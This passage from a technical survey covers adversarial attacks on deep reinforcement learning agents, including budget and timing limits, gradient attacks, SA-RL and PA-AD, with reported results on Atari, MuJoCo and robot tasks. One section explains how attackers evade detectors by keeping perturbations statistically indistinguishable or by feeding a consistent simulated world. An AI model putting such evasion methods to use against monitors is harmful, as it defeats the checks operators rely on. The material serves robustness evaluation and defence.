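Most evaluations let the attacker act at every step. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a cap on the number of attacked steps, partly because frequent interference is easier to notice. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses a perturbation δ_t and a switch b_t for each step:

$$\tilde{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma$$

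Without the cap, there are 2^L ways to set the switches, far too many to try. Lin and colleagues instead attack whenever the probability of the agent's most likely action exceeds that of its least likely action by some threshold. In Pong, this gap is wide when the ball is about to reach the paddle and narrow when the ball is far away, where a wrong move does no harm. At each of these steps, the attacker pushes the agent towards its least likely action. On average over five Atari games, attacking 25 per cent of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

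Both attacks picked each perturbation separately, and the result shows only that this method gains little from attacking more than a quarter of the steps. An attacker that plans ahead might use the remaining steps to manoeuvre the agent into a bad position, so the cap could still weaken it. The threshold also fixes the number of attacks only indirectly, so an evaluator who uses one should report the resulting attack rate.

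A limit can also tie each perturbation to the one before. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, start from the observation that real disturbances rarely reverse from one instant to the next. Wind that blows hard to the southeast will probably blow in a similar direction a moment later. With p_t for the perturbation at step t, they require

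$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}$$

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. A Hopper attacker would then need ten steps, or 0.08 seconds, to move an input from one end of its range to the other. If ε̄ = 0, the attacker must keep the same offset for the whole episode, which resembles the error of a badly calibrated sensor. If ε̄ is above 2ε, the second condition has no effect, because two perturbations of size ε cannot differ by more than 2ε.

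Tightening this limit should weaken the strongest attacker or leave it as it was. But when Liang and colleagues attacked agents trained with WocaR-PPO, a method for making agents robust, the attack did the most damage at a tight setting of 0.02, and the agents' returns rose as the limit loosened. The true worst-case return cannot rise as the limit loosens, so the searches under the looser limits must have missed attackers at least as harmful as those found under the tight one. Liang and colleagues suggest that the tight limit led to more damage because a narrower range of choices makes a good attack easier to find, and because steady pressure in one direction is hard for a walking robot to resist.

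An evaluator should therefore treat a low return found under a tight limit as an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return under every looser limit too. The same reasoning qualifies Liang and colleagues' claim that agents hardened against unrestricted attacks can fail against coupled ones, because an agent that withstood every attack within ε would also withstand the coupled ones. The failures show that these agents were less robust than tests with earlier attackers had suggested.

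### Staying undetected

A norm limits each perturbation separately, but a series of small perturbations can still look wrong. If a pendulum's reported angle jitters in a way that its reported speed cannot explain, a simple monitor will notice. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit how far the attacker may change the whole sequence of observations and actions that the agent experiences. Their attacker solves

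$$\min_{\nu}\; J(\pi \circ \nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\pi}\,\|\,\rho_{\pi,\nu}\big) \le \delta$$

Here ρ_π is the probability distribution over such sequences without an attack, and ρ_{π,ν} is the distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over sequences drawn from ρ_π, of the logarithm of each sequence's probability under ρ_π divided by its probability under ρ_{π,ν}. It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

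The condition limits every possible detector, however clever. If a detector raises a false alarm in a fraction f of clean cases and catches a fraction h of attacks, then

$$f \ln\frac{f}{h} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-h} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\pi}\,\|\,\rho_{\pi,\nu}\big)$$

At zero divergence h equals f, so the detector does no better than guessing. With a divergence of 0.1 per episode and false alarms in 3 per cent of clean cases, a detector that sees one episode can catch at most about 17 per cent of attacks. The divergences of independent episodes add up, so a detector that sees ten episodes can catch at most about 69 per cent. A threat model with a detection limit must therefore specify how much the detector sees.

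Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to show how staying undetectable limits an attacker. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attacker, its expected return is 1. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state and reduces the return to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time, which reveals the attack. To stay undetectable, the attacker reports B whenever the state is A, and reports A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, and its expected return is 1/6. Loosening δ lets the attacker reduce the return from 1/6 to 0.

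In longer tasks, an undetectable attacker can run a simulation. It picks a false but plausible starting state, computes what would follow from the agent's real actions under the normal rules, and shows the agent the result. The agent sees a consistent world that differs from the real one. This attacker needs a simulator, memory and permission to make large perturbations, so an attacker may be able to meet one strict limit only if other limits are loose.

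In tests on four control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the agent a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. It caught almost all the conventional attacks but very few of those trained under the KL limit. The conventional attacks did more damage if nobody acted on the alarm. When Franzmeyer and colleagues counted every detected attack as harmless, the attacks trained under the KL limit scored higher, and the conventional attacks scored close to zero. That rule assumes the agent can do something safe after an alarm, which may not be true of a robot in mid-stride.

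### What the attacker knows

Attackers are also limited by what they know. The survey by Wu and colleagues uses the usual three grades: a white-box attacker can read the network, a black-box attacker can only watch how the agent behaves, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. This knowledge affects which rules ν for altering observations the attacker is likely to find, but not which rules lie within the budget. For a frozen agent, what the attacker knows in advance therefore affects only the best-attack return and not the worst-case return.

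The four attacks on Sun and colleagues' standard Hopper agent described earlier differ in what they require.

| Attack | Reads the network's gradients | Uses rewards from trial episodes | Return left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change of action | yes | no | 1,410 |
| Lowest estimated value (Robust Sarsa) | yes | yes | 794 |
| SA-RL | no | yes | 636 |
| PA-AD | yes | yes | 160 |

SA-RL does more damage than two attacks that use gradients, because it learns from the results of whole episodes. More knowledge helps an attacker only if its method uses that knowledge well, but the difference can then be large. An Ant agent trained with SA-PPO had a return of 2,511 against SA-RL and −1,296 against PA-AD. Part of that gap comes from how efficiently the two methods search, since SA-RL has to choose 111 numbers at every step.

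The secrecy of the network is therefore weak evidence that the agent is robust. An evaluator who has the weights can get closer to the worst-case return by letting the attacker use them, even if real attackers won't have them.

The allowed set also depends on what the attacker sees during an episode. For instance, an attacker that sees nothing can use only patterns fixed in advance.

### Memory and training effort

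The 2020 analysis by Zhang and colleagues assumes an attacker that sees only the current state and always responds to a given state with the same false observation. These restrictions do not weaken the attacker against an agent without memory. The frozen agent and the environment together form a single MDP in which the attacker's action is the false observation, and in a discounted MDP some fixed rule based only on the current state is always optimal. A coupled attacker, which must remember its last perturbation, therefore still gives a valid upper bound on the return under the ordinary budget.

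The argument fails once something else carries over from step to step. If the agent has a memory, as DreamerV3 does, its next action depends on earlier observations, and an attacker that knows only the current state may miss the best moment to act. The attacker also needs memory to stay within some limits. Under a cap on attacked steps, it must know how many it has left, and under a detection limit, it must know what it has already shown. In all these cases, letting the attacker remember can lower the agent's score, so an evaluation that gives only the agent a memory is likely to overstate the agent's robustness.

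Training effort, like knowledge, affects the search for an attack but doesn't change which attacks are allowed. More effort can lower the best-attack return, provided the evaluator keeps the best attacker found so far. As a simple check in 2020, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of gradient steps per attack from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, and the returns fell no further. This suggests that the attack had reached its limit, but it doesn't rule out a better attack of another type, particularly one that plans over many steps.

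### Changing the world before the episode begins

Attacks on observations need access to the agent's inputs at every step, which few outsiders have. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) study an attacker who rearranges the environment only once, before the episode starts, and only into an arrangement that could arise in normal operation.

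The test bed is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions into pots and serve the soup. One agent controls both cooks. The attacker may put an onion or a dish on an empty counter within reach, or put onions into an empty pot, and may make at most three such changes. An ℓp ball would be a poor way to limit the attacker here, because adding an object usually switches an entry in the agent's input from 0 to 1, and the infinity norm gives the same distance for one added onion as for ten.

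To find harmful arrangements, Wang and Liu record normal games and use the network's gradients to estimate how much each possible object would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. They discard arrangements that often occur in normal play and combine the objects with the largest estimated effect. The table shows average scores on the Cross kitchen layout.

| Agent | Normal start | Random objects | Chosen objects |
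|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play agent, after extra training | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 |
| RADIAL, trained against small norm-limited changes in its inputs | 287.6 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Agent trained by Wang and Liu on altered starts | 459.7 | 279.4 | 196.3 |

Random objects alone removed 91 per cent of the standard agent's score. This is mostly a failure to generalise, because every counter is empty at the start of a normal game and the agent seems to have learned little about kitchens that start any other way. RADIAL's training gave some protection. Under the chosen attack, the RADIAL agent kept more of its score than the standard agent in five of six layouts, but it still lost at least 62 per cent of its normal score in every layout. Robustness within a norm ball is therefore poor evidence of robustness to misplaced objects.

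The search was far from exhaustive. Against RADIAL on Cross, the chosen objects did no more harm than random ones. Wang and Liu also average over the ten arrangements their method rates highest, so the worst arrangement would give a lower score than the one in the table.

An attack on the environment, unlike an attack on observations, can make the task itself harder. If the attacker blocks the only door, even a perfect agent will fail. When an attacker may change the environment, the evaluator should therefore also report what a capable agent can score in the changed environment. In Overcooked, the agent trained on altered starts still scored 196, so the kitchen remained usable and most of the standard agent's loss came from its policy rather than from a harder task.

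### What a threat model must state

- The goal: the quantity that the attacker tries to lower or raise, such as the return or the probability of a collision.
- The access point: observations, actions, the environment's state or another player's moves. For observations, also whether the attacker acts before or after rounding and normalisation.
- The size: the norm or other distance, the budget, the scale of the numbers, and the equivalent in grey levels or physical units.
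- The permitted results: whether an altered observation or state must be one that could really occur.
- The timing: which steps the attacker may attack, how many in total, and how fast a perturbation may change.
- Detection: which detector is present, its false-alarm rate, how many episodes it sees, and what happens after an alarm.
- Knowledge in advance: the network's weights and gradients, the rewards, a simulator, or behaviour only.
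- Knowledge during the episode: the true state, the agent's internal memory, and the attacker's own record of earlier steps.
- The effort: the training steps for each attacker, the number of settings and restarts tried, and whether the search began afresh for each agent.

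## From one-step attacks to a learned worst case

Once a threat model has fixed the set of allowed attackers, the evaluator has to search that set for the strongest one. Most early searches treated each step of an episode separately. At every step, the attack picks the observation in B(s) that it finds most harmful by some measure, without accounting for what the attacker could do later. One-step attacks take little compute and researchers still use them, but they differ in how they measure harm and in which failures they miss.

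### What one-step attacks optimise

Huang and colleagues lower the probability of the agent's preferred action. They assume that the most probable action, a*, is the right one, and use FGSM to increase the loss

$$J(\tilde{s}) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s})$$

A deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest value, so it has no action probabilities for an attack to lower. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the action values into probabilities when they compute the attack, but the agent still acts on the values.

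This loss does not account for which actions gain the lost probability. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0. An attack that moves the agent from the first action to the second succeeds according to the loss, but it lowers the value of the agent's action by only 0.1.

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, steer the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated value, a_w, by minimising −log π(a_w|s̃). They prove that this maximises the probability of the worst action, which follows almost directly from the formula. They also describe a version without gradients, which draws several random perturbations, checks which action the agent would take after each one, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest value in the true state. Both versions need a value function, and they use the one the agent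 learned in training, assuming it is close to correct.

When actions are continuous, as Hopper's torques are, there is no list from which to pick the worst. The attack instead follows the gradient of the action value through the policy, in small steps:

$$\tilde{s}_{k+1} = \text{proj}_{B(s)}\big[\tilde{s}_k - \eta\,\nabla_{\tilde{s}_k} Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}_k))\big]$$

Here η is the step size, and the projection returns any observation outside B(s) to the nearest allowed one. The first argument of Q stays at the true state s because a false observation does not move the robot. Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that the original version let both arguments change, so it searched partly for observations that resemble bad situations rather than ones that lead to bad actions. The corrected form worked better.

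The same confusion weakens the attack on agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO learns the value of states, V(s), but not of actions, so when Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to PPO, they had to look for the observation s̃ with the lowest V(s̃). But an observation of a robot about to fall may make the policy output torques that do little harm to a robot standing upright. On Walker and HalfCheetah, this attack did less damage than random noise with the same budget.

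Zhang and colleagues' maximal action difference attack uses no value function. It looks for the observation that changes the agent's distribution over actions the most, as measured by the KL divergence. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance matrix Σ, this means maximising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

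The gradient of this expression is zero at s̃ = s, so the search adds random noise to get started. The attack has some theoretical support, because an agent whose action probabilities barely change under attack can lose only a limited amount of return. But a large change in action doesn't always do harm, since a walking robot, for instance, may be able to move a raised leg in several ways without losing speed.

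Robust Sarsa, from the same paper, returns to action values but learns them afresh for the frozen agent. It runs the agent without an attack, records what happens, and trains a network Q to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \text{ near } a_i} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes the value of each action agree with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next action. The second penalises sharp changes in value between neighbouring actions. Without this penalty, an error in the network could give a harmless action a very low value, and the gradient would lead the attack towards it. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 such networks per agent, with different settings, and reported the most damaging attack.

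Robust Sarsa accounts for long-term consequences, but its values come from an agent that is not under attack. It therefore measures the harm of one false observation as if every later observation were true.

### Why planning matters

A small example shows what a one-step attack can miss. An agent is in state A, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent observes A correctly, it earns 1 and stays there. If the attacker shows it a nearby state A′ instead, it earns 2 and moves to state C, where it earns 0 forever.

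An attacker that minimises the next reward compares 1 with 2 and leaves the observation alone. The agent then earns 1 at every step, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An attacker that plans ahead accepts the higher reward now, shows A′ at once, and leaves the agent with a return of 2. The lowest return the attacker can force from A satisfies

$$V(A) = \min\big(1 + 0.9\,V(A),\; 2\big)$$

Starting from V(A) = 0, repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives 1, then 1.9, then 2, where it stays. The first two values correspond to attackers that look only one or two steps ahead, and for them letting the agent stay in A still seems better.

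An attack guided by the unattacked agent's values would also solve this case. Without an attack, staying in A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and leaving is worth 2, so the attacker shows A′. Such an attack can fail when the damage requires more than one false observation. Suppose showing A′ now sends the agent to a new state B instead of C. In B, the agent earns 1 and returns to A if it observes B correctly. If the attacker shows it B′, it earns 0 and moves to C.

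| Choice in state A | Value if nobody attacks later | Value if the attacker also acts in B |
|---|---|---|
| Show A | 10 | 10 |
| Show A′ | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 |

The unattacked agent's values make A′ look good for the agent, so an attacker that relies on them leaves the observation alone and the agent still gets a return of 10. The planning attacker again reduces the return to 2. Similarly, a walking robot may recover from one false reading but not from ten that all push it the same way.

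The remedy is to estimate the values again with the attacker in place. Based on the first estimate, the attacker should show B′ in state B, which reduces the value of B from 10 to 0. The second estimate includes this drop, so A′ becomes the better choice in A. Repeating this process is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, with the attacker as the learner. A one-step attack that uses exact values from the unattacked agent is the first round of policy iteration.

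### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper makes this precise with the state-adversarial MDP, an ordinary MDP with a perturbation set B(s) added. For a frozen policy π and a fixed attacker ν, the value of a state under attack is

$$V_{\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{\nu}(s')\Big]$$

The false observation ν(s) appears only in the policy, so the attacker's choice at this step changes only the probabilities of the agent's next action. What happens after that depends on the state the agent reaches and on the attacker's later choices. The strongest attacker can therefore assume that it will also act optimally from the next state onwards, and choose the current observation accordingly:

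$$V_*(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_*(s')\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal attacker, and the equation for V(A) above is a special case.

To show that the equation has exactly one solution, write 𝓛V for the result of putting any set of values V into the right-hand side. For two sets of values V₁ and V₂,

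$$\big|(\mathcal{L}V_1)(s) - (\mathcal{L}V_2)(s)\big| \;\le\; \gamma \max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big|V_1(s') - V_2(s')\big| \;\le\; \gamma \max_{s'} \big|V_1(s') - V_2(s')\big|$$

The first inequality holds because the minima of two functions differ by at most the largest difference between the functions. The rewards are the same in both functions, so they cancel. The second inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged.

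Each application of 𝓛 therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, which makes 𝓛 a contraction. There can be only one solution, because applying 𝓛 to two different solutions would bring them closer together, yet a solution is unchanged by 𝓛. For the same reason, applying 𝓛 repeatedly converges to the solution from any starting values. With γ = 0.99, about 230 applications reduce the error to at most a tenth of its initial size.

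For a small task, this gives an exact algorithm that goes through every state, tries every observation in B(s), keeps the lowest value, and repeats until the values stop changing. The result is the agent's true worst-case return, not an upper bound on it. The method needs the transition probabilities and a list of all states, so it cannot handle Ant. Even if the attacker could only shift each of Ant's 111 inputs fully up or fully down, it would have about 2.6 × 10³³ choices at every step.

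Larger tasks need a method that learns from experience. As mentioned earlier, the frozen agent and its environment merge into a single MDP in which the attacker is the one that acts. Zhang and colleagues construct it as follows:

- The states are the true states of the original task.
- The attacker's action is the false observation s̃.
- The probability of reaching s′ is the original transition probability averaged over the agent's response, Σ_a π(a|s̃) P(s′|s, a).
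- The attacker's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed.
- An observation outside B(s) earns the attacker a penalty so large that the best policy never uses one.

In the example with states A and C, the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 2, so an attacker that stays within B(s) can never receive a total below −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Any penalty worse than −20 therefore rules out illegal observations.

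Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policy in this MDP is the strongest attacker in the original task. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes no random choices, so the strongest attacker doesn't need to make any. The evaluator can search for this attacker with any algorithm that trains agents, because the attacker's task is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

### SA-RL

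The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues turns this result into the attack that later work calls SA-RL. The attacker is a neural network of the same size as the agent's. Each step of its training runs as follows:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ so that it lies within B(s), which makes the penalty for illegal observations unnecessary.
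3. The frozen agent receives the clipped observation and chooses an action.
4. The environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′ as the attacker's experience.

After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's weights to increase the attacker's reward and so reduce the agent's. The attacker learns only from what happens after each perturbation, including the effects of later perturbations.

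The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for four standard PPO agents, with the same budgets as before.

| Task | No attack | Critic-based attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

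On Hopper and Walker, SA-RL lowers the return by about a fifth compared with Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa brings the robot almost to a halt, while SA-RL makes it travel backwards. Backward travel probably takes a long series of coordinated perturbations, and an attack that assumes the agent will recover after each step is unlikely to start one.

A weak attack can also make an ineffective defence look good. Zhang and colleagues tested a Hopper agent that had trained against Pattanaik and colleagues' attack. Its return was 2,755 without an attack and 2,681 under the critic-based attack, so it would have looked robust on that test alone. SA-RL reduced its return to 291, less than half of the standard agent's return under the same attack.

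Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the trained attacker. The lemma proves that the best policy in the merged MDP is the strongest attacker, but doesn't guarantee that PPO will find it. The network can represent only some attackers, PPO learns from noisy samples, and it may settle on an attacker that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different one would do more harm. The search also gets harder as the number of inputs grows, and SA-RL does badly on images, where it must choose a value for every pixel. Even on the locomotion tasks, the result depends on the training settings, so Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers for each agent and kept the strongest.

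Their own results show that this was not always enough. They tested seven kinds of agent on each of the four tasks, and in 5 of the 28 cases Robust Sarsa left a lower return than the best SA-RL attacker. An optimal attacker would never leave a higher return than another attacker under the same limits, except through sampling error. Some of the five gaps could be due to chance, but on Walker one agent's return was 3,239 under Robust Sarsa and 3,663 under SA-RL, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors. PA-AD's much stronger result on the standard Hopper agent is clearer evidence that SA-RL can fail to find the strongest attacker.

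### When the policy itself is the weakness

An attacker can exploit two weaknesses. The neural network's output may change sharply after a tiny change in its input, and the policy may depend on distinctions that the attacker can hide. The grid world described earlier isolates the second weakness, because the agent's policy is a table and there is no network error to exploit. The agent earns 1 when it reaches the target, which ends the episode, and loses 1 each time it enters a trap.

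An attacker trained on the merged MDP keeps sending the agent into a trap, so the agent never reaches the target. The agent's undiscounted losses grow without limit, but its discounted return, with γ = 0.9, cannot fall below −10. A smoother network would not help, because each move in the table is correct for the cell reported in the agent's observation.

Memory helps the agent. If the attacker is fixed and the agent can learn, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which it has to infer the true state from unreliable reports. A single report may fit several cells, but an agent that remembers its earlier moves and reports can rule some of them out. Zhang and colleagues used an existing solver to find a policy for this problem. With only eight memory states, the policy earned close to the full reward despite the attack.

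That result holds only against the attacker the policy was built to defeat. A new attacker trained against the eight-state policy might find other weaknesses.

On the locomotion tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. They also trained some agents against a learned attacker, updating the attacker and then the agent in each round. The table shows the lowest return across six types of attack, including SA-RL. The SA-RL attacker also had an LSTM when the agent did.

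| Task | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, memory | Trained against an attacker, no memory | Trained against an attacker, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |

Memory made little difference to agents with ordinary training, and on HalfCheetah the agent with memory did worse. Among agents trained against an attacker, those with memory did better on all four tasks. An agent trained without false observations has no reason to learn to check its observations against earlier ones.

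The agent's problem is harder than the attacker's in another way. For any frozen policy, one attacker is the most harmful from every state. But Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that when each policy faces its own strongest attacker, there may be no best policy for every state among those without memory. In the three-state example mentioned earlier, a policy that always takes the first action has a value under attack of 100 in two states and 0 in the third, while the random policy has a value of 50 in all three. No policy without memory can raise the third state's value above 0 and still keep 100 in both of the others.

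### Newer gradient-based attacks

Gradient-based attacks remain common because they need much less training, or none. For example, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a one-step attack that follows the gradient of a learned action value. Other recent work tries to fix specific weaknesses of these attacks.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, criticise attacks that sample one action from the policy and push the agent away from it. The sample adds noise, and the agent may have other actions nearby that work just as well. Their attack, DAPGD, instead maximises the Bhattacharyya distance between the agent's action distributions before and after the perturbation:

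$$-\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\,\pi(a \mid s)}\; da$$

The Bhattacharyya distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The idea is similar to the maximal action difference attack. For normal distributions with the same fixed covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is a quarter of the KL divergence, so an attack that follows only the sign of the gradient would take the same steps with either. The choice between them can matter only if the spread of the agent's actions also depends on its observations.

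Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on three simulated driving tasks. They compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD) and TPGD. PGD repeats small gradient steps, here to push the agent away from a sampled action. TPGD is a variant that uses the KL divergence. The table gives the lowest average reward for each attack, using either 50 or 100 gradient steps.

| Task | No attack | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
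|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

They report that DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67 per cent more than the best alternative, averaged over the tasks. Most of this advantage comes from Button, where the reduction was 45 per cent larger. On Goal and Circle, it was only about 6 and 5 per cent larger. The gap between PGD and the other two attacks is much wider on these tasks, which suggests that attacking the whole distribution matters more than the choice of distance.

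DAPGD still treats each step separately. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine gradients with planning in an attack called STAR. The gradient determines whether each input moves up or down, and a network trained on the agent's long-term return decides how far. For input i, the perturbation is

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\, m_i(s)\, \text{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i}\Big), \qquad m_i(s) \in \{\beta,\, 1 - \beta\}$$

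Here J measures the change in the agent's action, and β lies between 0 and 1. The network only sorts the inputs into two groups, one for each size of change. This is much easier than choosing every perturbation from scratch, but it excludes most of the allowed attackers. If the most harmful plan requires moving an input against the gradient, STAR cannot find it.

In tests on two simulated four-legged robots, STAR reduced Aliengo's average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622 and ANYmal's from 1.141 to 0.714. For each robot, the best of the other gradient-based attacks reduced the reward to 0.674 and 0.782, respectively. The experiments support the method better than the accompanying theorems do. The theorems depend on the sum, over all actions, of the difference between the attacked and original action probabilities. This sum is always zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

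A closely related attack, AGMR, also adjusts β during training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AGMR reduced ANYmal's reward on flat ground from 0.975 to 0.623, while the best alternative reduced it to 0.777. That gap is about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance, because each attack was run for only ten episodes and the results varied widely. The STAR and AGMR experiments suggest that planning improves on gradients alone. However, neither set of experiments includes SA-RL, PA-AD or Robust Sarsa, so they do not show whether the new attacks come closer to the worst case than these earlier ones, which also considered long-term return.

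Gradient-based attacks can also miss harmful inputs, as they did with the image classifiers discussed earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning had smaller input gradients than models trained on labelled examples, and the direction of the gradient was less stable from one step of the attack to the next. Both effects make it harder for PGD to find a harmful input. An evaluator whose gradient-based attacks do little damage should therefore also run an attack that uses no gradients, such as SA-RL.

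## Searching over the agent's actions instead of its inputs

SA-RL, the learned attacker that Zhang and colleagues introduced, has to choose a value for every number the agent observes, which means eleven numbers per step in Hopper. An Atari agent usually receives four stacked frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and SA-RL is ineffective at that scale. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers on 13 combinations of game and agent, for 5 or 10 million frames each, and every score stayed within 9 per cent of the score under random noise. This is probably because an untrained SA-RL attacker produces something close to random noise, which these agents ignore, so the attacker gets no change in score to learn from.

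An Atari game offers the agent at most 18 actions, far fewer than the possible observations, so Sun and colleagues split the attack into two parts. A learned policy decides which way to push the agent's choice of action, and a separate optimisation finds a false observation that has this effect. They call the method Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD).

### The policies an attacker can reach

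As noted earlier, an attacker ν that alters only observations in effect replaces the agent's policy π with another policy, π∘ν. The budget determines which replacements are possible:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\epsilon}(\pi) = \{\pi \circ \nu : \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every state } s\}$$

The strongest attacker makes the agent follow the policy in this set with the lowest return. Many different images can lead to the same action probabilities, and a search over policies treats them all as one candidate.

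Nobody can list this set for a real network, but Sun and colleagues prove that an attacker can ignore most of it. Take a state with two actions, where the agent normally picks the first with probability 0.6. Suppose that allowed observations can move this probability anywhere between 0.45 and 0.8. Then either 0.45 or 0.8 does at least as much harm as any value in between. With more actions, the attacker can push the probabilities in more directions. The outermost boundary consists of the reachable policies that go as far as possible in their own direction in every state. Formally, π′ is on the boundary if there is no state s and no θ > 0 for which some reachable policy has the action probabilities

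$$\pi'(\cdot \mid s) + \theta\,\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The theorem states that the boundary always contains a strongest attack. To see why, change the agent's action probabilities p in one state s and keep the rest of the policy fixed. Let R_p be the discounted reward the agent expects to collect between leaving s and next returning to it, and let C_p be the expected discount factor on its return. Then

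$$V(s) = R_p + C_p V(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(s) = \frac{R_p}{1 - C_p}$$

Both R_p and C_p are averages over the agent's actions, so they change linearly as p moves along a straight line. A ratio of two linear functions only rises, only falls or stays constant, as long as its denominator never reaches zero. Here the denominator is at least 1 − γ. The values of the other states move in the same direction as V(s) or stay the same.

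Suppose a strongest attack stops short of the boundary in state s. Moving from the agent's original probabilities to the attacked ones cannot have raised the value, because the attacker could have left the observation in s unchanged. Moving further in the same direction therefore cannot raise it either, so an attack that goes all the way to the boundary is at least as strong.

The attacker still has to find the right direction to push the policy. In a small task with two states and three actions, Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with three one-step attacks. All four pushed the policy to the edge of the allowed region, but only PA-AD reached the point on the edge with the lowest value.

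### The director and the actor

PA-AD consists of a director, which is a network trained by reinforcement learning, and an actor, which needs no training and works from the agent's own network. One step runs as follows:

1. The director receives the true state s and outputs a direction d or, for some agents, a target action.
2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation s̃ that pushes the agent's policy as far as possible that way.
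3. The frozen agent receives s̃ and chooses an action.
4. The environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The program stores s, d, −r and s′ as the director's experience, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director.

Because the director learns from whole episodes, it can plan ahead. In Pong, for instance, it can learn to move the paddle away well before the ball arrives, without learning which pixel changes cause that movement.

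The actor's problem depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

- An agent that draws its action at random from a list: the direction d has one number per action, and these numbers sum to zero because the agent's probabilities must still sum to 1. The actor makes the change π(·|s̃) − π(·|s) as large as it can, subject to the change pointing exactly along d.
- A deterministic agent with a list of actions: the director names a target action a, and the actor maximises π(a|s̃) minus the highest probability of any other action. If the result is positive, the agent takes action a. For a deep Q-network, Sun and colleagues first convert the action values into probabilities.
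- An agent with continuous actions: the director outputs a target such as three torques for Hopper, and the actor minimises the distance between the agent's action and the target. If the agent draws its torques from a normal distribution, the actor aims the mean at the target, and a more elaborate version also controls the spread.

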